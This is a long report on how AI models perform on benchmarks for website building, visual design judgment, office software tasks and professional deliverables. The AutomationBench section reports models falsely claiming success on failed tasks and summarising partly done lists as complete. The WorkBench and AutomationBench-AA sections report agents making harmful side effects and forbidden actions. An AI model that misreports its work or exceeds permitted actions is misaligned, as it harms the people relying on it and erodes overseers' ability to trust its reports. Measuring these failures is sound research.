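People rarely describe a whole website in one request. They look at a first version and ask for changes, sometimes by drawing on a screenshot. *FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with 100 conversations of ten turns each and 3,676 tests. In one conversation, the user first asks for a personal blog with a comment section, then for a Like button on every comment, then for a rotating selection of featured posts. A model simulates the user and adapts each request to the current state of the site. It makes the request either in writing or with sketches and notes on a screenshot. A browser agent tests the final site.

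Models often damaged earlier features while adding new ones. Wu and colleagues measure this with a forgetting rate:

forgetting rate = 1 − (earlier tests passed at the end / earlier tests passed when the model first built those features)

Some tests that pass while a model is building a site's features fail on the finished site. If 40 tests passed during building and only 32 of them pass at the end, the failure rate is 20%. With written requests, this rate was 21.4% for GPT-4o, 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The failures usually happened when several requests concerned the same part of the page. For example, a model asked to add a second button to a section might overwrite the first.

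Most of this forgetting was avoidable. In one variant, a browser agent tried out the site after each turn, checked it against all the requests so far, and reported faults for the model to fix. GPT-4o's forgetting rate fell to 0.4%, and the share of tests it passed rose from 56.0% to 65.3%. Repeating all the earlier requests to the model without trying out the site reduced the forgetting rate only to 6.3%.

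Most models did worse when the request was a drawing than when it was written. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 75.0% of the tests with written requests and 68.7% with drawings, and the open model Qwen3-VL-30B dropped from 54.1% to 39.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 did better with drawings, passing 59.3% against 45.5% with written requests. Wu and colleagues examined 608 tests that two models had failed only with drawings. The most common fault was that the model had copied the layout in a sketch but not the behaviour. For example, it drew navigation arrows that did not change the page.

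But only 76% of the drawings, which GPT-4o had made, matched what the user was supposed to want, compared with 98% of the written requests. The researchers later had Gemini 3.0 Flash draw instead, which raised the figure to 95%, and tested three open models again. Qwen3-VL-30B now passed 53.1%, almost as many as with written requests. For Gemma3-12B, the gap between scores with written and drawn requests shrank from 13.4 points to 7.5. Much of the apparent difficulty with visual feedback therefore came from the simulated user.

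Vague requests were a bigger obstacle. GPT-4o passed 23.9% of the tests when the simulated user answered direct questions but volunteered no details, and 16.4% when the user stated only minimal requirements and otherwise chose among options the model offered.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two proprietary models from 2025, so their forgetting rates are weak evidence about Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer benchmarks put more weight on work with existing pages. *WebCoder* (2026) introduces 40 tasks in which an agent receives four or five requirements one at a time, and a separate agent then checks the finished application against all of them. In *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), half of the 70 web tasks involve repairing, extending, reviewing, testing or converting existing material, so a model that can only create new pages cannot do well.

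### A dialog box that fails a keyboard user

An agent can click through a whole page and still miss some faults. In an invented example, a user asks an agent to add a confirmation box to a page of saved reports, each with a Delete button. Clicking the button dims the page and opens a box with the question "Delete this report?" and the choices Cancel and Delete. The box looks right in a screenshot and works with a mouse, so a testing agent that clicks Cancel and sees the box disappear would pass it.

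Keyboard users press Tab to move between controls and Enter to activate the focused one, which browsers normally mark with an outline.

1. The user tabs to the Delete button of the third report and presses Enter. The box opens, but the focus stays on the button behind it. A screen reader may announce nothing at all.
2. The user presses Tab and expects to reach Cancel. The focus moves instead to the fourth report, which is dimmed and partly covered by the box.
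3. The user presses Escape to close the box. Nothing happens, because the agent wrote no code for that key.
4. After tabbing through all the remaining reports, the user reaches the box and chooses Cancel. The box disappears and the focus with it, so the user may have to start again from the top of the page.

HTML, the language of web pages, has a dialog element that prevents all this. When a page opens it as a modal dialog, the browser moves the focus into the box and blocks the mouse and keyboard from reaching anything behind it. Pressing Escape closes the box, and the focus returns to the button that opened it.

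Google's Chrome team found that coding agents often mishandle keyboard focus. Its *Top 10 things AI gets wrong in web development* (Chrome for Developers, November 2026) describes focus as one of the biggest accessibility gaps in the team's tests. Agents fail to move focus into a newly opened view or to return it afterwards. Many build their own mechanism for keeping focus inside a box instead of using the dialog element. They also make every button in a toolbar a separate stop for the Tab key, so a keyboard user may have to press Tab dozens of times to get past the toolbar.

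Agents also often fail people who get dizzy or nauseous from large movements on a screen. These people can set their device to reduce motion, and a page should respect that setting. Agents usually make ordinary animations do so, but often not newer features such as smooth scrolling or animations that follow the scroll bar. In forms, agents get many of the basics right but often mishandle details such as error messages. *Testing Google's "modern-web-guidance" skill against a real React app* (Alfy, 2026) reports that they also tend to disable the submit button to prevent invalid input, and attributes such patterns to training data that is a few years old. It also describes a layout that uses an old unit to set an element to the full height of the screen. On many phones, the browser's address bar then pushes the bottom of the element out of view. WebUIProof tests pages in a laptop-sized window,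 and UI2App takes its screenshots in one, so neither is likely to catch this problem.

To measure such failures, the Chrome team gives two agents the same request but gives only one of them Modern Web Guidance, a collection of guides to good web practice that Google publishes for coding agents. Each guide lists conditions that a page following its advice must meet, and the team checks both pages against them. On 9 November 2026, frontier coding agents passed an average of 52% of the checks without the guides and 91% with them.

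The requests do not name the features an agent should use. According to the project's documentation, *modern web guidance src*, programs check the resulting pages in a browser, including their behaviour and accessibility. The team calibrates these checks so that a reference solution passes all of them and a deliberately poor page passes none. Without guidance, agents failed 48% of the checks, a share the team calls the "opportunity". The guides raised the pass rate by 39 points, which the team calls the "uplift", and so removed about four-fifths of the failures.

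Neither percentage describes websites in general, because the checks concentrate on things that models tend to get wrong. Chrome for Developers' *Modern Web Guidance 1.0* describes the guides as targeting "verified AI knowledge gaps". The checks cover speed and security as well as accessibility. The guided agents had advice from the same guides that the checks came from, and the team revises the guides based on the results. Google wrote the advice, set the test and published the score, though Firefox and Microsoft's Edge have since joined the project, which makes it less dependent on one company. The comparison is good evidence that agents can follow such advice when they have it, which is relevant to why they leave these things out unprompted.

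The Japanese publishing platform note tested two frontier coding agents on copies of its production code, and Google reported the results in *How note inc. boosted modern web guideline adherence from 61% to 94%*. The agents built six interface features, including a delete confirmation box, a sign-up form and a list of questions with answers that fold open. Each agent built each feature five times under three conditions: without modern web guidelines, with the guidelines present in the project, and with an explicit instruction to consult them. Programs checked the pages from all 180 runs in two browser engines against 19 criteria. Without the guidelines, one agent met 60.8% of the criteria and the other met 75.8%. Their scores were 76.5% and 86.2% when the guidelines were merely present, and 94.0% and 90.0% when the agents were told to consult them. So the unaided score varies considerably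 with the agent and the tasks, and making the guidelines available is not enough to get their full benefit.

In May 2026, Roselli, in *Maybe Don't Rely on Google's "Modern Web Guidance"*, examined a folding panel of statistics that Google's coding tool Antigravity had produced using an early version of the guidance and Google's own showcase request. The animation did not work in Firefox, and the page broke the standard web accessibility rules. The guidance already covered two of the errors, but the tool had not picked up the relevant part. One page from one request cannot show how often such failures happen. Roselli also suggested continuing to use tested libraries of ready-made components, because a dialog box from such a library contains the same code every time. Coyier, in *Modern Web Guidance*, was more satisfied and found that the guidance handled older browsers and preferences such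 as reduced motion well. For version 1.0 of the guidance, accessibility experts who rely on assistive technology every day tested the guides for user-facing features.

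## Are the interfaces that models make well designed?

A page on which every button works can still be ugly, dull or generic. A client wants a page to meet the brief by containing what they asked for. They also want visual quality, such as readable type and a clear layout, and perhaps originality, so that nobody mistakes the page for a competitor's. Models that almost always meet the brief still make pages of middling visual quality that tend to resemble one another.

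### Meeting the brief with similar pages

*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 160 briefs for screens such as dashboards, listings and settings pages. One brief asks for a mortgage application screen for a company called Hearthline. It supplies the borrower's name and address, a purchase price of $420,000 and a down payment of $84,000, but leaves the layout and style to the model. The page must meet 18 criteria. For example, it must show the exact price and a control for moving to the next step, and any loan amount on the page must be $336,000.

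Every model met more than 90% of the criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 99.2%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 99.1%, while human designers given the same briefs met 98.0%. These scores are far higher than those on tests of working applications, partly because the criteria are easier to meet. For example, the mortgage page must show a button for the next step, but no criterion requires the button to work.

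Rusia and colleagues measured originality by scoring how much pairs of pages differed, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. When models from different companies worked from the same brief, their pages were more like each other (0.592 on average) than like a human designer's (0.764). The researchers also wrote each task for two different kinds of business, to see how much a designer's work changed with the client. A model's two pages averaged 0.581, compared with 0.902 for the human pairs. One model's pages for two unrelated tasks averaged 0.811, so they still differed less than the human pairs did for the same task.

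GPT-6 Astra has its own style and keeps repeating it. Its pages differed most from those of other models (0.646) but changed least from one business to another (0.472). More expensive pages were not more original. A typical page by Claude Fable 5.1 cost $5.33 and one by Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 12 cents, but Gemini's pages were more original.

These results depend on what counts as similar. The same product card with a new title and icon is still the same design, so comparing two screenshots dot by dot would be misleading. The researchers' program works in five steps:

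1. It opens both pages in a browser and divides each into segments, such as a navigation bar, a table or a panel.
2. Two image models turn a picture of each segment into a list of numbers. The researchers trained an extra layer so that new wording, icons, colours or spacing hardly change these numbers, while removing or rearranging parts does.
3. The program pairs each segment with its closest match on the other page, or leaves it unpaired if nothing there is similar enough.
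4. It adds up the similarities of the pairs, with more weight for large segments and for those visible without scrolling. Dividing by the total weight of the heavier page gives a layout similarity L.
5. It compares the two colour schemes separately, which gives a colour similarity C.

The score for the pair is then

distinctiveness = 1 − (0.9 × L + 0.1 × C)

Two pages with a layout similarity of 0.4 and a colour similarity of 0.6 have a distinctiveness of 0.58, close to the average for two models. Colour makes up only a tenth of the score, so the models' pages are alike mainly in layout.

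People's judgments broadly agree with the similarity score. Reviewers labelled 100 pairs of designs as either distinct or rehashes. A randomly chosen rehash had a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen distinct pair 85% of the time. In another test, reviewers chose which of two pairs was more alike. The score matched their joint choice in 82.5% of cases, while any two reviewers agreed in 85.0%.

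The comparison with people is less reliable. The human designers adapted examples from public design galleries, which the models did not have. The two pages in a human pair could also come from different people, while a model's two pages always came from the same model. One designer working alone might also repeat favourite layouts. The researchers also did not measure how much two people's pages differ when they work from the same brief. The researchers all work for Kombai, which sells a design tool that it says "goes beyond familiar AI defaults".

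A page can also be distinctive without being good. Seed 1.6 Flash, one of 18 models tested besides the main 15, scored 0.810 for originality, higher than the human designers, but met only 73.7% of the criteria.

### Naming a flaw and fixing it

*AUV-BENCH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how models and professional designers judge visual quality. The designers rated 1,395 web pages from 1 to 5 on eight aspects, including colour, typography and layout, and seven leading models rated the same pages. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.57 with the designers', where 1 would mean an identical order. The designers often disagreed among themselves, so no model could have matched them all. Their agreement was 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

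The researchers next damaged some pages, for example by making the spacing irregular or the type inconsistent. In each of 660 cases, a model saw the original and the damaged version and had to say which was damaged, what kind of flaw it had and where. Claude Opus 5 did best. It picked the damaged version about 91% of the time, but got all three answers right in only 24.7% of cases.

Models were much better at repairs. Each model received the damaged page's code, a screenshot and the model's own diagnosis, and had to fix the code. Programs checked that the flaws were gone, the content was intact and the rest of the page looked the same. Opus 5 succeeded in 75.6% of cases, and the other leading models succeeded in 34.2% to 70.0%.

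So a model can often fix a flaw that it cannot fully describe. Deng and colleagues also tested whether models were more likely to repair a page when they had correctly diagnosed its flaws. They counted a diagnosis as correct if the model chose the damaged version and named exactly the right kinds of flaw, even if it got the location wrong. The correlation between correct diagnoses and successful repairs ranged from 0.07 for Qwen3.7-Plus to 0.44 for Kimi K3, so models did not always fix the flaws they named.

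A correct diagnosis does help a model repair a page. On the pages that Qwen3.8 Max had diagnosed correctly, its repair rate was 24.2 percentage points higher when it could refer to its diagnosis than when it could not. Kimi K3's rate rose by 17.2 points with correct diagnoses but fell by 17.5 points when it relied on wrong ones.

Models can make some repairs without seeing the page. If one gap in a list is 7 pixels and every other gap is 16, a model can find and correct the error from the code. Without the screenshot, Kimi K3's success rate fell only from 57.3% to 53.8%. Qwen3.8 Max relied much more on the screenshot, and its rate fell from 54.7% to 25.3%.

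Models are weakest when nobody tells them something is wrong. Deng and colleagues had two models rate the damaged pages without mentioning the damage. Qwen3.8 Max gave 86.4% of them the same overall rating as the originals, and Qwen3.7-Plus 83.5%. A model that reviews its own page this way could easily miss a flaw it is able to repair.

Finally, the models designed pages from written requirements and supplied text and images. GPT-5.4 rated the results, and the researchers adjusted its ratings to match the designers' scale. The seven leading models averaged between 2.78 and 3.18 out of 5. In the rating guide, a 3 generally means acceptable work with several noticeable problems. Letting the models revise their code in Anthropic's Claude Code harness did not consistently help, and they then averaged between 3.03 and 3.13. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol now have successors, which may do better.

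### What public votes reward

The best-known rankings of AI web design come from public votes. On the website Arena, a visitor types a request, two anonymous models each build a page, and the visitor picks the better one. Arena turns these choices into Elo-style ratings. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, visitors also see applications that contain errors, so a model can lose votes for a page that does not work.

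The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the standings every week. Its *AI大模型周榜* (2026) for the week to 22 November lists Claude Fable 5.2 first for front-end work with 1824 points and Opus 5.5 second with 1819. Their margins of error were 16 and 11 points, so the two were effectively tied. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed with 1772, Gemini 4 Carbon with 1769 and GPT-6.2 Astra with 1766. The 58-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra means that voters would choose Fable's page over Astra's about 58% of the time. Such leads do not last long. IT之家 reported Kimi K3 at the top of the list in July, and by late November it was 22nd.

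Six of the 15 models in Design Creativity Bench also appear in the November standings. In the table, "originality" is how much a model's pages differ from those of other companies' models, and "variety" is how much its own pages change from one business to another.

| Model | Criteria met | Originality | Variety | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.2% | 0.557 | 0.574 | 1819 |
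| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1% | 0.646 | 0.472 | 1764 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.8% | 0.642 | 0.487 | 1743 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 97.6% | 0.623 | 0.617 | 1670 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.8% | 0.547 | 0.615 | 1659 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96.3% | 0.576 | 0.596 | 1658 |

The six models rank in the same order with voters as they do for meeting the brief, but Opus 5.5, the voters' favourite, is the second least original. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, and a stronger model may simply do better both with voters and at meeting the brief. Still, it makes sense that originality would win few votes, because a voter sees only two pages and cannot tell that thousands of others look like the winner.

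Design Arena, another voting site, has published some data on what wins votes. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, overtook Claude Fable 5 in its ranking for web pages made in a single reply. According to IT之家's *超越Claude Fable 5* (2026), GLM-5.2's win rate was 6.0 percentage points higher when it used ready-made code libraries, such as those for charts and 3D graphics, but only 1.2 points higher when it designed the interaction carefully. GLM-5.2 also used Tailwind, a popular styling toolkit, in 91% of sessions, compared with 57% for Fable 5, and Design Arena suggested that this difference might have lost Fable votes. These are correlations, and people who ask for a chart may have different tastes from other voters. Still, standard components and striking graphics seem to do well in quick comparisons.

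A quick vote has some value because visitors to a real site also form an impression quickly, and no checklist captures that impression. But a voter is unlikely to try the page with a keyboard or come back the next day to check that the basket has kept its contents. A model can also win most of its comparisons with mediocre pages. In Deng and colleagues' study, where an AI model compared the pages, Kimi K3 won 79.5% of its comparisons but averaged only 3.18 out of 5. Its opponents included several small models that often produced very poor pages.

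### A course website that was accurate but joyless

Mollick gave Fable 5.2 a much larger design job when he asked it for a literature-course website. The poet W. H. Auden taught the original course at the University of Michigan in 1941, and it had 6,000 pages of reading. Mollick wanted a fun and engaging version that would teach people about poetry instead of punishing them. Fable 5.2 did the research, writing, design and programming. It covered all 35 major works on Auden's list and had other agents criticise the text and check the facts. Mollick also checked the result with help from other AI models and found no major errors.

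The first version, though, was a fifteen-week course with tests. Mollick called it "a brutal slog through the most boring webpages" and asked for something beautiful. The model then made a childish game in which visitors had to ring bells, and Mollick had to give more feedback. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, the model also wrote confident interpretations without considering what Auden had said about the poem. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had noticed none of them itself.

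Mollick admits that the request may have been too vague. This is a reasonable defence of the bell-ringing game, because "something beautiful" leaves almost everything open. A human designer could have misread it too, but would have wasted less work by showing Mollick a sketch first. The defence is weaker for the first version, because a fifteen-week course with tests is an odd response to a request for fun. Epoch's cluttered chart is even harder to blame on a vague request, since the model had many examples of the style Epoch wanted.

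The same defence applies to the similar-looking pages in Design Creativity Bench. Rusia and colleagues did not ask for unusual designs, so they measured what models do by default, and a request for something distinctive might have produced more varied pages. The defence does not explain the results on damaged pages in AUV-Bench, where models were shown both versions and asked a precise question about what was wrong. The best model gave a complete answer only a quarter of the time.

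## How good are models at routine tasks in office software?

Frontier models now correctly complete almost all routine tasks like booking a meeting or updating a customer's record when the request is clear and the records are tidy. Such tasks depend far less on taste than designing a website does. If someone asks for half an hour with a colleague at the earliest free time tomorrow, only one slot is right, and a program can check whether the model booked it. Models do much worse when a task requires exact formatting, involves outdated or misleading records, or would take a person an hour or more.

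### Meetings, mail and customer records

The clearest success is on WorkBench, a simulated workplace from 2024. It has a calendar with 300 events, an inbox with 500 emails, records of website traffic, a list of 200 customers and a board of 300 project tasks. An agent gets a request, 26 tools for reading and changing these records, and up to 20 steps. A program then compares the records with the correct final state, so the agent can take any route but fails if it makes a single wrong change.

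In March 2024, the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 43% of the 690 tasks in the WorkBench benchmark. Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, ran 24 models on the benchmark and found that Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the tasks. Nine models from five companies scored above 80%.

Harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person, fell from 26% of tasks with GPT-4 to 1.9% with Fable 5. Fable 5 failed only about 16 tasks, but it did something harmful in about 13 of them, while GPT-4 did harm in fewer than half of its failures. These figures come from Styles and Miller, and they contradict the pair's statement that the strongest agents now fail "almost entirely in harmless ways".

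The remaining mistakes can be basic. In one task, the user asks for a meeting with Dmitri if he has any overdue tasks. Two of his tasks are due today and unfinished, so nothing is overdue yet, but the model books the meeting anyway. Many of the search tools return at most five results, as their descriptions note, but models sometimes receive five events and assume there are no more.

The rise from 43% to 97.7% somewhat exaggerates the progress. Styles and Miller corrected tasks that had wrong answers or misleading wording, and these corrections alone raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57% on a rerun. The 2024 harness also made models write their commands as free text, and GPT-4 often got the format wrong. The tasks and answers have been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on them. Still, none of this is likely to account for most of the improvement, though real inboxes are larger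 and messier than the test's.

Cheaper models are less safe to run unsupervised. Qwen3.5 completed 70.7% of tasks for about a third of a cent each, compared with 36 cents for Fable 5, but had harmful side effects in 21.4% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better value. It completed 95.5% of tasks at about 8 cents each and had harmful side effects in 2.9%.

### Formatting a document exactly

Models did far worse on an exam in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. In *Mind the Gap*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark OfficeEval from 200 practical tasks in China's National Computer Rank Examination, which certifies office skills. A program makes 7,118 checks on the finished files. One check, for example, awards 0.8 points out of 100 if a particular phrase in a Word document is in the right font. The score is the average share of points earned, so a model gets credit for a partly correct document.

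Microsoft researchers tested models in two ways. In the single-turn test, a model was given the instructions and pictures of the document, and had one reply to write a complete program that would edit it. In the agent test, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code were given the exam paper and files, and had an hour to write code, run it and fix errors. The agents could also control the Office programs directly, while the single-turn models had to use a few standard code libraries.

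| System | Word | Excel | PowerPoint | Overall | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, single turn | 30.2% | 55.9% | 23.2% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single turn | 41.6% | 44.9% | 24.0% | 36.6% | 61.5% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 42.3% | 66.3% | 50.7% | 53.0% | 98.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 57.4% | 82.2% | 67.0% | 68.8% | 99.0% |

Crashes caused many of the single-turn models' lost points but hardly any of the agents'. The agents' code ran on 98% to 99% of tasks, yet Codex lost almost a third of the points and Claude Code almost half.

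One of the easier Excel tasks shows how this can happen. The workbook has average high and low temperatures for each month over three years. The candidate must:

1. merge the cells of the title row and fill four columns with the averages and extremes for each month, using the functions AVERAGE, MAX and MIN;
2. make every temperature above 28 stand out in light red and every one below 12 in green, and add bars in a given shade of purple to the four new columns;
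3. draw a line chart of those columns in "Style 3" with "Layout 5", add two titles, place it in cells A17 to H33 and rename the sheet;
4. sort and filter a second sheet of sales records.

The formulas suit a model well because the instructions name both the functions and the cells. The chart is harder. A person can pick Style 3 from a gallery in Excel, but a program has to set the internal values behind that name, which the instructions don't give. If it sets the wrong ones, Excel may draw the chart in another style without reporting an error, so the agent's code runs successfully but the chart fails the check. Six of this task's 20 checks concern the chart, and five concern formulas and cell contents. In one Excel task, Opus 4.7 got every formula right but lost 13 points on the chart.

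Lv and colleagues sorted Codex's errors and attributed about 90% of the loss to wrong details, where Codex attempted the right operation but used the wrong style name, colour code, unit or other property. Skipped or misunderstood instructions accounted for about 2%, and crashes for most of the rest. The researchers did not inspect every error by hand, and their method may count too many as wrong details.

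How much these errors matter depends on the job. In one Word task, Opus 4.7 built a footer by hand instead of inserting the template named in the instructions. A reader might not notice this, but someone who has to follow a company template probably would. A wrong colour or font is easier to see. The exam is a better guide to work that must match a house style than to work that only has to be readable.

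Codex averaged above 60, the pass mark for the full exam, which also includes multiple-choice questions. Answers that exam candidates had shared online averaged 95.5%, but people had time to prepare these, so the figure doesn't measure how a typical candidate performs. When everything was translated into English, GPT-5.5's single-turn score rose only to 40.0% and Opus 4.7's fell slightly, so the Chinese text doesn't explain the low scores.

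Repeated attempts at repair did not always help. Codex scored lower than GPT-5.5's single reply on 23 of the 200 tasks, sometimes because its later changes damaged a working document.

### Finding figures in a large archive

Office work also includes finding the right numbers to put in a spreadsheet. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from the software company Databricks, tests this with 133 questions about almost a century of US Treasury Bulletins. The archive has 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers. Each question has one correct answer, which a program can check.

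An agent can copy a number correctly from the right month's bulletin and still give the wrong answer, because units change over the years, footnotes alter what a figure means, and later bulletins revise earlier statistics. Bulletins from before 1996 are scans of paper, and Databricks removed the searchable text that many of the files contained.

The models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly from memory and fewer than 12% with access to the web. Agents using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 34.1% when given the archive itself, and none reached 50%. Databricks then used its own software to convert the pages into structured text, which raised scores by a relative 16.1% on average, enough to take an agent from 34% to about 40%. Poor reading of the pages therefore explains some of the errors, but probably not most of them. The results date from March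 2026, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

### Following a company's rules

Shepard and Salimans (2026) created *AutomationBench* at Zapier, whose software connects business applications. Its tasks combine routine changes to records with rules that the agent has to find. Each task takes place in a simulated company, and together the tasks cover 47 applications. The agent sends commands directly to the applications instead of clicking on a screen, and must first find the right commands among about 500.

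Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* explains one task in full. In it, a user says the company has just closed the Meridian Corp Platform Deal and asks the agent to mark the deal as won and notify the right team.

1. The customer database lists similar deals with Meridian Corp, Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation. The agent must update only the first.
2. The deal is worth €120,000. A spreadsheet gives an exchange rate of 1.10 dollars from 10 January and another of 1.30 from 25 January. The newer rate makes the deal worth $156,000.
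3. The customer's entry from December puts it in the middle tier, but a newer one from January puts it in the top tier, "Enterprise".
4. An email in the inbox contains the rules for notices. News of an Enterprise deal goes to the executive team. If the customer has an urgent support case open, a second team must also hear about it.
5. There is such a case, but it is filed under the customer's parent company.

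A program checks that the agent has updated the right deal and sent both notices with the correct details. It also checks that three other teams received no notice. An agent that does everything else correctly but misses the parent company's case gets zero.

In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, at 9.9%. Models also tended to report success when they had failed. Opus 4.7 did so in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. These false reports make it hard to save time, because someone has to check every task to find the failures. When a task involved a list of emails or sales leads, models often dealt with only some of the items and then wrote a summary as if they had finished.

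Scores have since risen quickly. In September, OpenAI reported 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gain was larger than on any coding test in the same announcement. In early December, the best scores on Zapier's leaderboard were 68% in marketing and in operations, 65% in finance, 59% in sales, 46% in customer support and 43% in human resources. Versions of Google's Gemini 4 led in every field except human resources, where GPT-6.2 Astra was first. The six scores average about 58%, but no single model achieved all of them.

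Artificial Analysis runs its own version, *AutomationBench-AA*, with a different scoring rule. An agent gets partial credit for the objectives it completes, but loses credit if it does something forbidden. In late November, Gemini 4 Neon ranked first with 79.3%. It completed about 94% of objectives if forbidden actions are ignored.

Such a model can still fail many whole tasks, as with the web applications in JoyFrontBench. If it meets each objective 94% of the time, it would meet all of five independent objectives only 73% of the time. Forbidden actions lower the success rate further. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted an average of 0.55 per task for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.66 for GPT-5.5.

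The benchmark's tasks are deliberately difficult, so its scores don't describe the average office request. Zapier based the tasks on workflows that customers had tried to automate and complained about. Shepard and Salimans used AI models to help write the tasks. When a task was too easy, they made it harder, for example by adding irrelevant data and similar names. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 97% of a separate set of simple tasks without such obstacles, but scored 1.5% on the benchmark.

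### Working across a whole desktop

OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on longer jobs on a simulated desktop computer, with ordinary programs and 31 websites such as an email service and a bank. In one of its 108 tasks, an agent has to submit an expense claim. It must follow a PDF guide to an old-fashioned claims website, work out the correct amount from messy receipts, and trace the order through emails and bank records. While the agent works, a new email arrives that changes the task. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent must notice it and ask. A model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

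The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The paper gives Claude Opus 4.8 a partial score of 54.8%, which is the average share of checkpoints passed, with some weighted more heavily than others. The model's full-completion rate, the share of tasks on which it passes every checkpoint, is only 20.6%. Epoch AI reports this stricter measure.

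In August, Snorkel AI listed Claude Opus 5 first, with a partial score of 77.7% and a full-completion rate of 44.3%. Six other entries for the same model had full-completion rates between 29.0% and 36.9%, so the settings matter a great deal. Anthropic reported 77.9% and 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Steel.dev, which collects such results, warns that Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. OpenAI reported partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.2% for Opus 5, using only the tasks that work without internet access.

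Agents' errors seem to be concentrated in certain tasks. If Opus 5 had a 77.7% chance of passing each checkpoint, independently of the others, it would almost never pass 27 in a row. Yet it completed 44.3% of the tasks, so it must have missed many checkpoints in others.

XLANG Lab and its collaborators found that agents could generally operate the programs and write the code. The agents failed because they forgot a condition, missed a message that arrived during the work, guessed instead of asking the user, or didn't check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

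### What makes a routine task hard

The original OSWorld tasks take people about two minutes, and models have nearly solved them. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Fable 5 at 86.0% on a checked version of the test. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on that version but fully completed only 20.6% of tasks on *OSWorld 2.0*. Task length probably explains much of the gap, since the full-completion rate falls towards zero on the longest tasks. But longer tasks also have more checkpoints and more hidden information, so the effect of length can't be isolated from this comparison. Agents also struggled with some tasks that people found easy.

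Short tasks can also be hard. On AutomationBench, Opus 4.7 averaged only 12.6 steps per task. The main difficulty is finding the right records and ignoring the wrong ones. Even small models scored around 80% to 100% when Shepard and Salimans gave them hints about which commands to use and what information they needed, though not the actual names, amounts or dates.

The number of applications seems to matter less. Tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) involve an average of 3.45 applications, compared with 1.34 in the original OSWorld and 2.44 in OSWorld 2.0. They also have about nine subgoals that the agent must complete in order. Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on the original, a fairly small drop given the extra steps.

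The best models have almost solved WorkBench even though it gives no partial credit, so strict grading alone doesn't make a test hard. Strictness matters most when a task has many separate requirements, as in AutomationBench and OSWorld 2.0. OfficeEval gives partial credit and its instructions spell out what to do, but agents still lose points because they don't know exactly how Office represents the style or layout they need.

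A low score can also reflect a severe test that people would do badly on too. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 office tasks suitable for a junior employee, which took people 2.32 hours on average. A program awards points for each requirement met and deducts points for damage that someone would have to repair. The best of the five models tested, all from Chinese companies, scored 17.91, and people working without AI scored only 27.79.

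## How good are models at complete professional deliverables?

A deliverable is a finished piece of work for an employer or client, such as a market report, a slide deck or a set of floor plans. One serious fault can be enough for the recipient to send it back. Frontier models often match professionals when an assignment includes everything they need and calls for an ordinary document. They still fail on most projects that involve scattered information or require video, 3D models or other visual work, although their success rate on real freelance projects rose quickly in the first half of 2026.

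### Epoch's tests on its own work

*How close is AI to taking my job?* describes Epoch AI's first attempt to hand its work to models. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks that people had done there, mostly Ho's own, to cover the main weaknesses that hold AI back. The best agents of the time failed all three, but Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

The Epoch Automation Reports, which grew out of this trial, contain 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Epoch graded six models by the criteria it applies to employees, so a score of 100% on a task would mean that a model could take it over. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% and did not reach 100% on any task.

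According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models did well on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, but worse when they had to design informative experiments or interpret results. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with clearly defined tasks. Hong and colleagues warn that models scoring 65% may have met the easier criteria, so they aren't necessarily 65% of the way to automating the work. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

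Some failures are easy for a manager to catch. Anyone could see that Fable 5.1's graph was too cluttered and ask for a simpler version. It was harder to spot that GPT-6 Astra's key finding in the pilot experiment came from its own low token budget. A careful researcher who saw so many runs without an answer would first suspect the set-up, but someone who read only the write-up might have believed the finding. They would probably have had to look at the individual runs to find the error.

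Epoch has partly handed basic chart-making over to models, but this is a much narrower job than deciding what a graphic should show. Removing such solved tasks from the tests also holds the average score down. If Epoch keeps removing them, the score could stay near 65% while models take over more of the work.

None of the six models that Hong tested in November met the standard either. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many conventional benchmarks.

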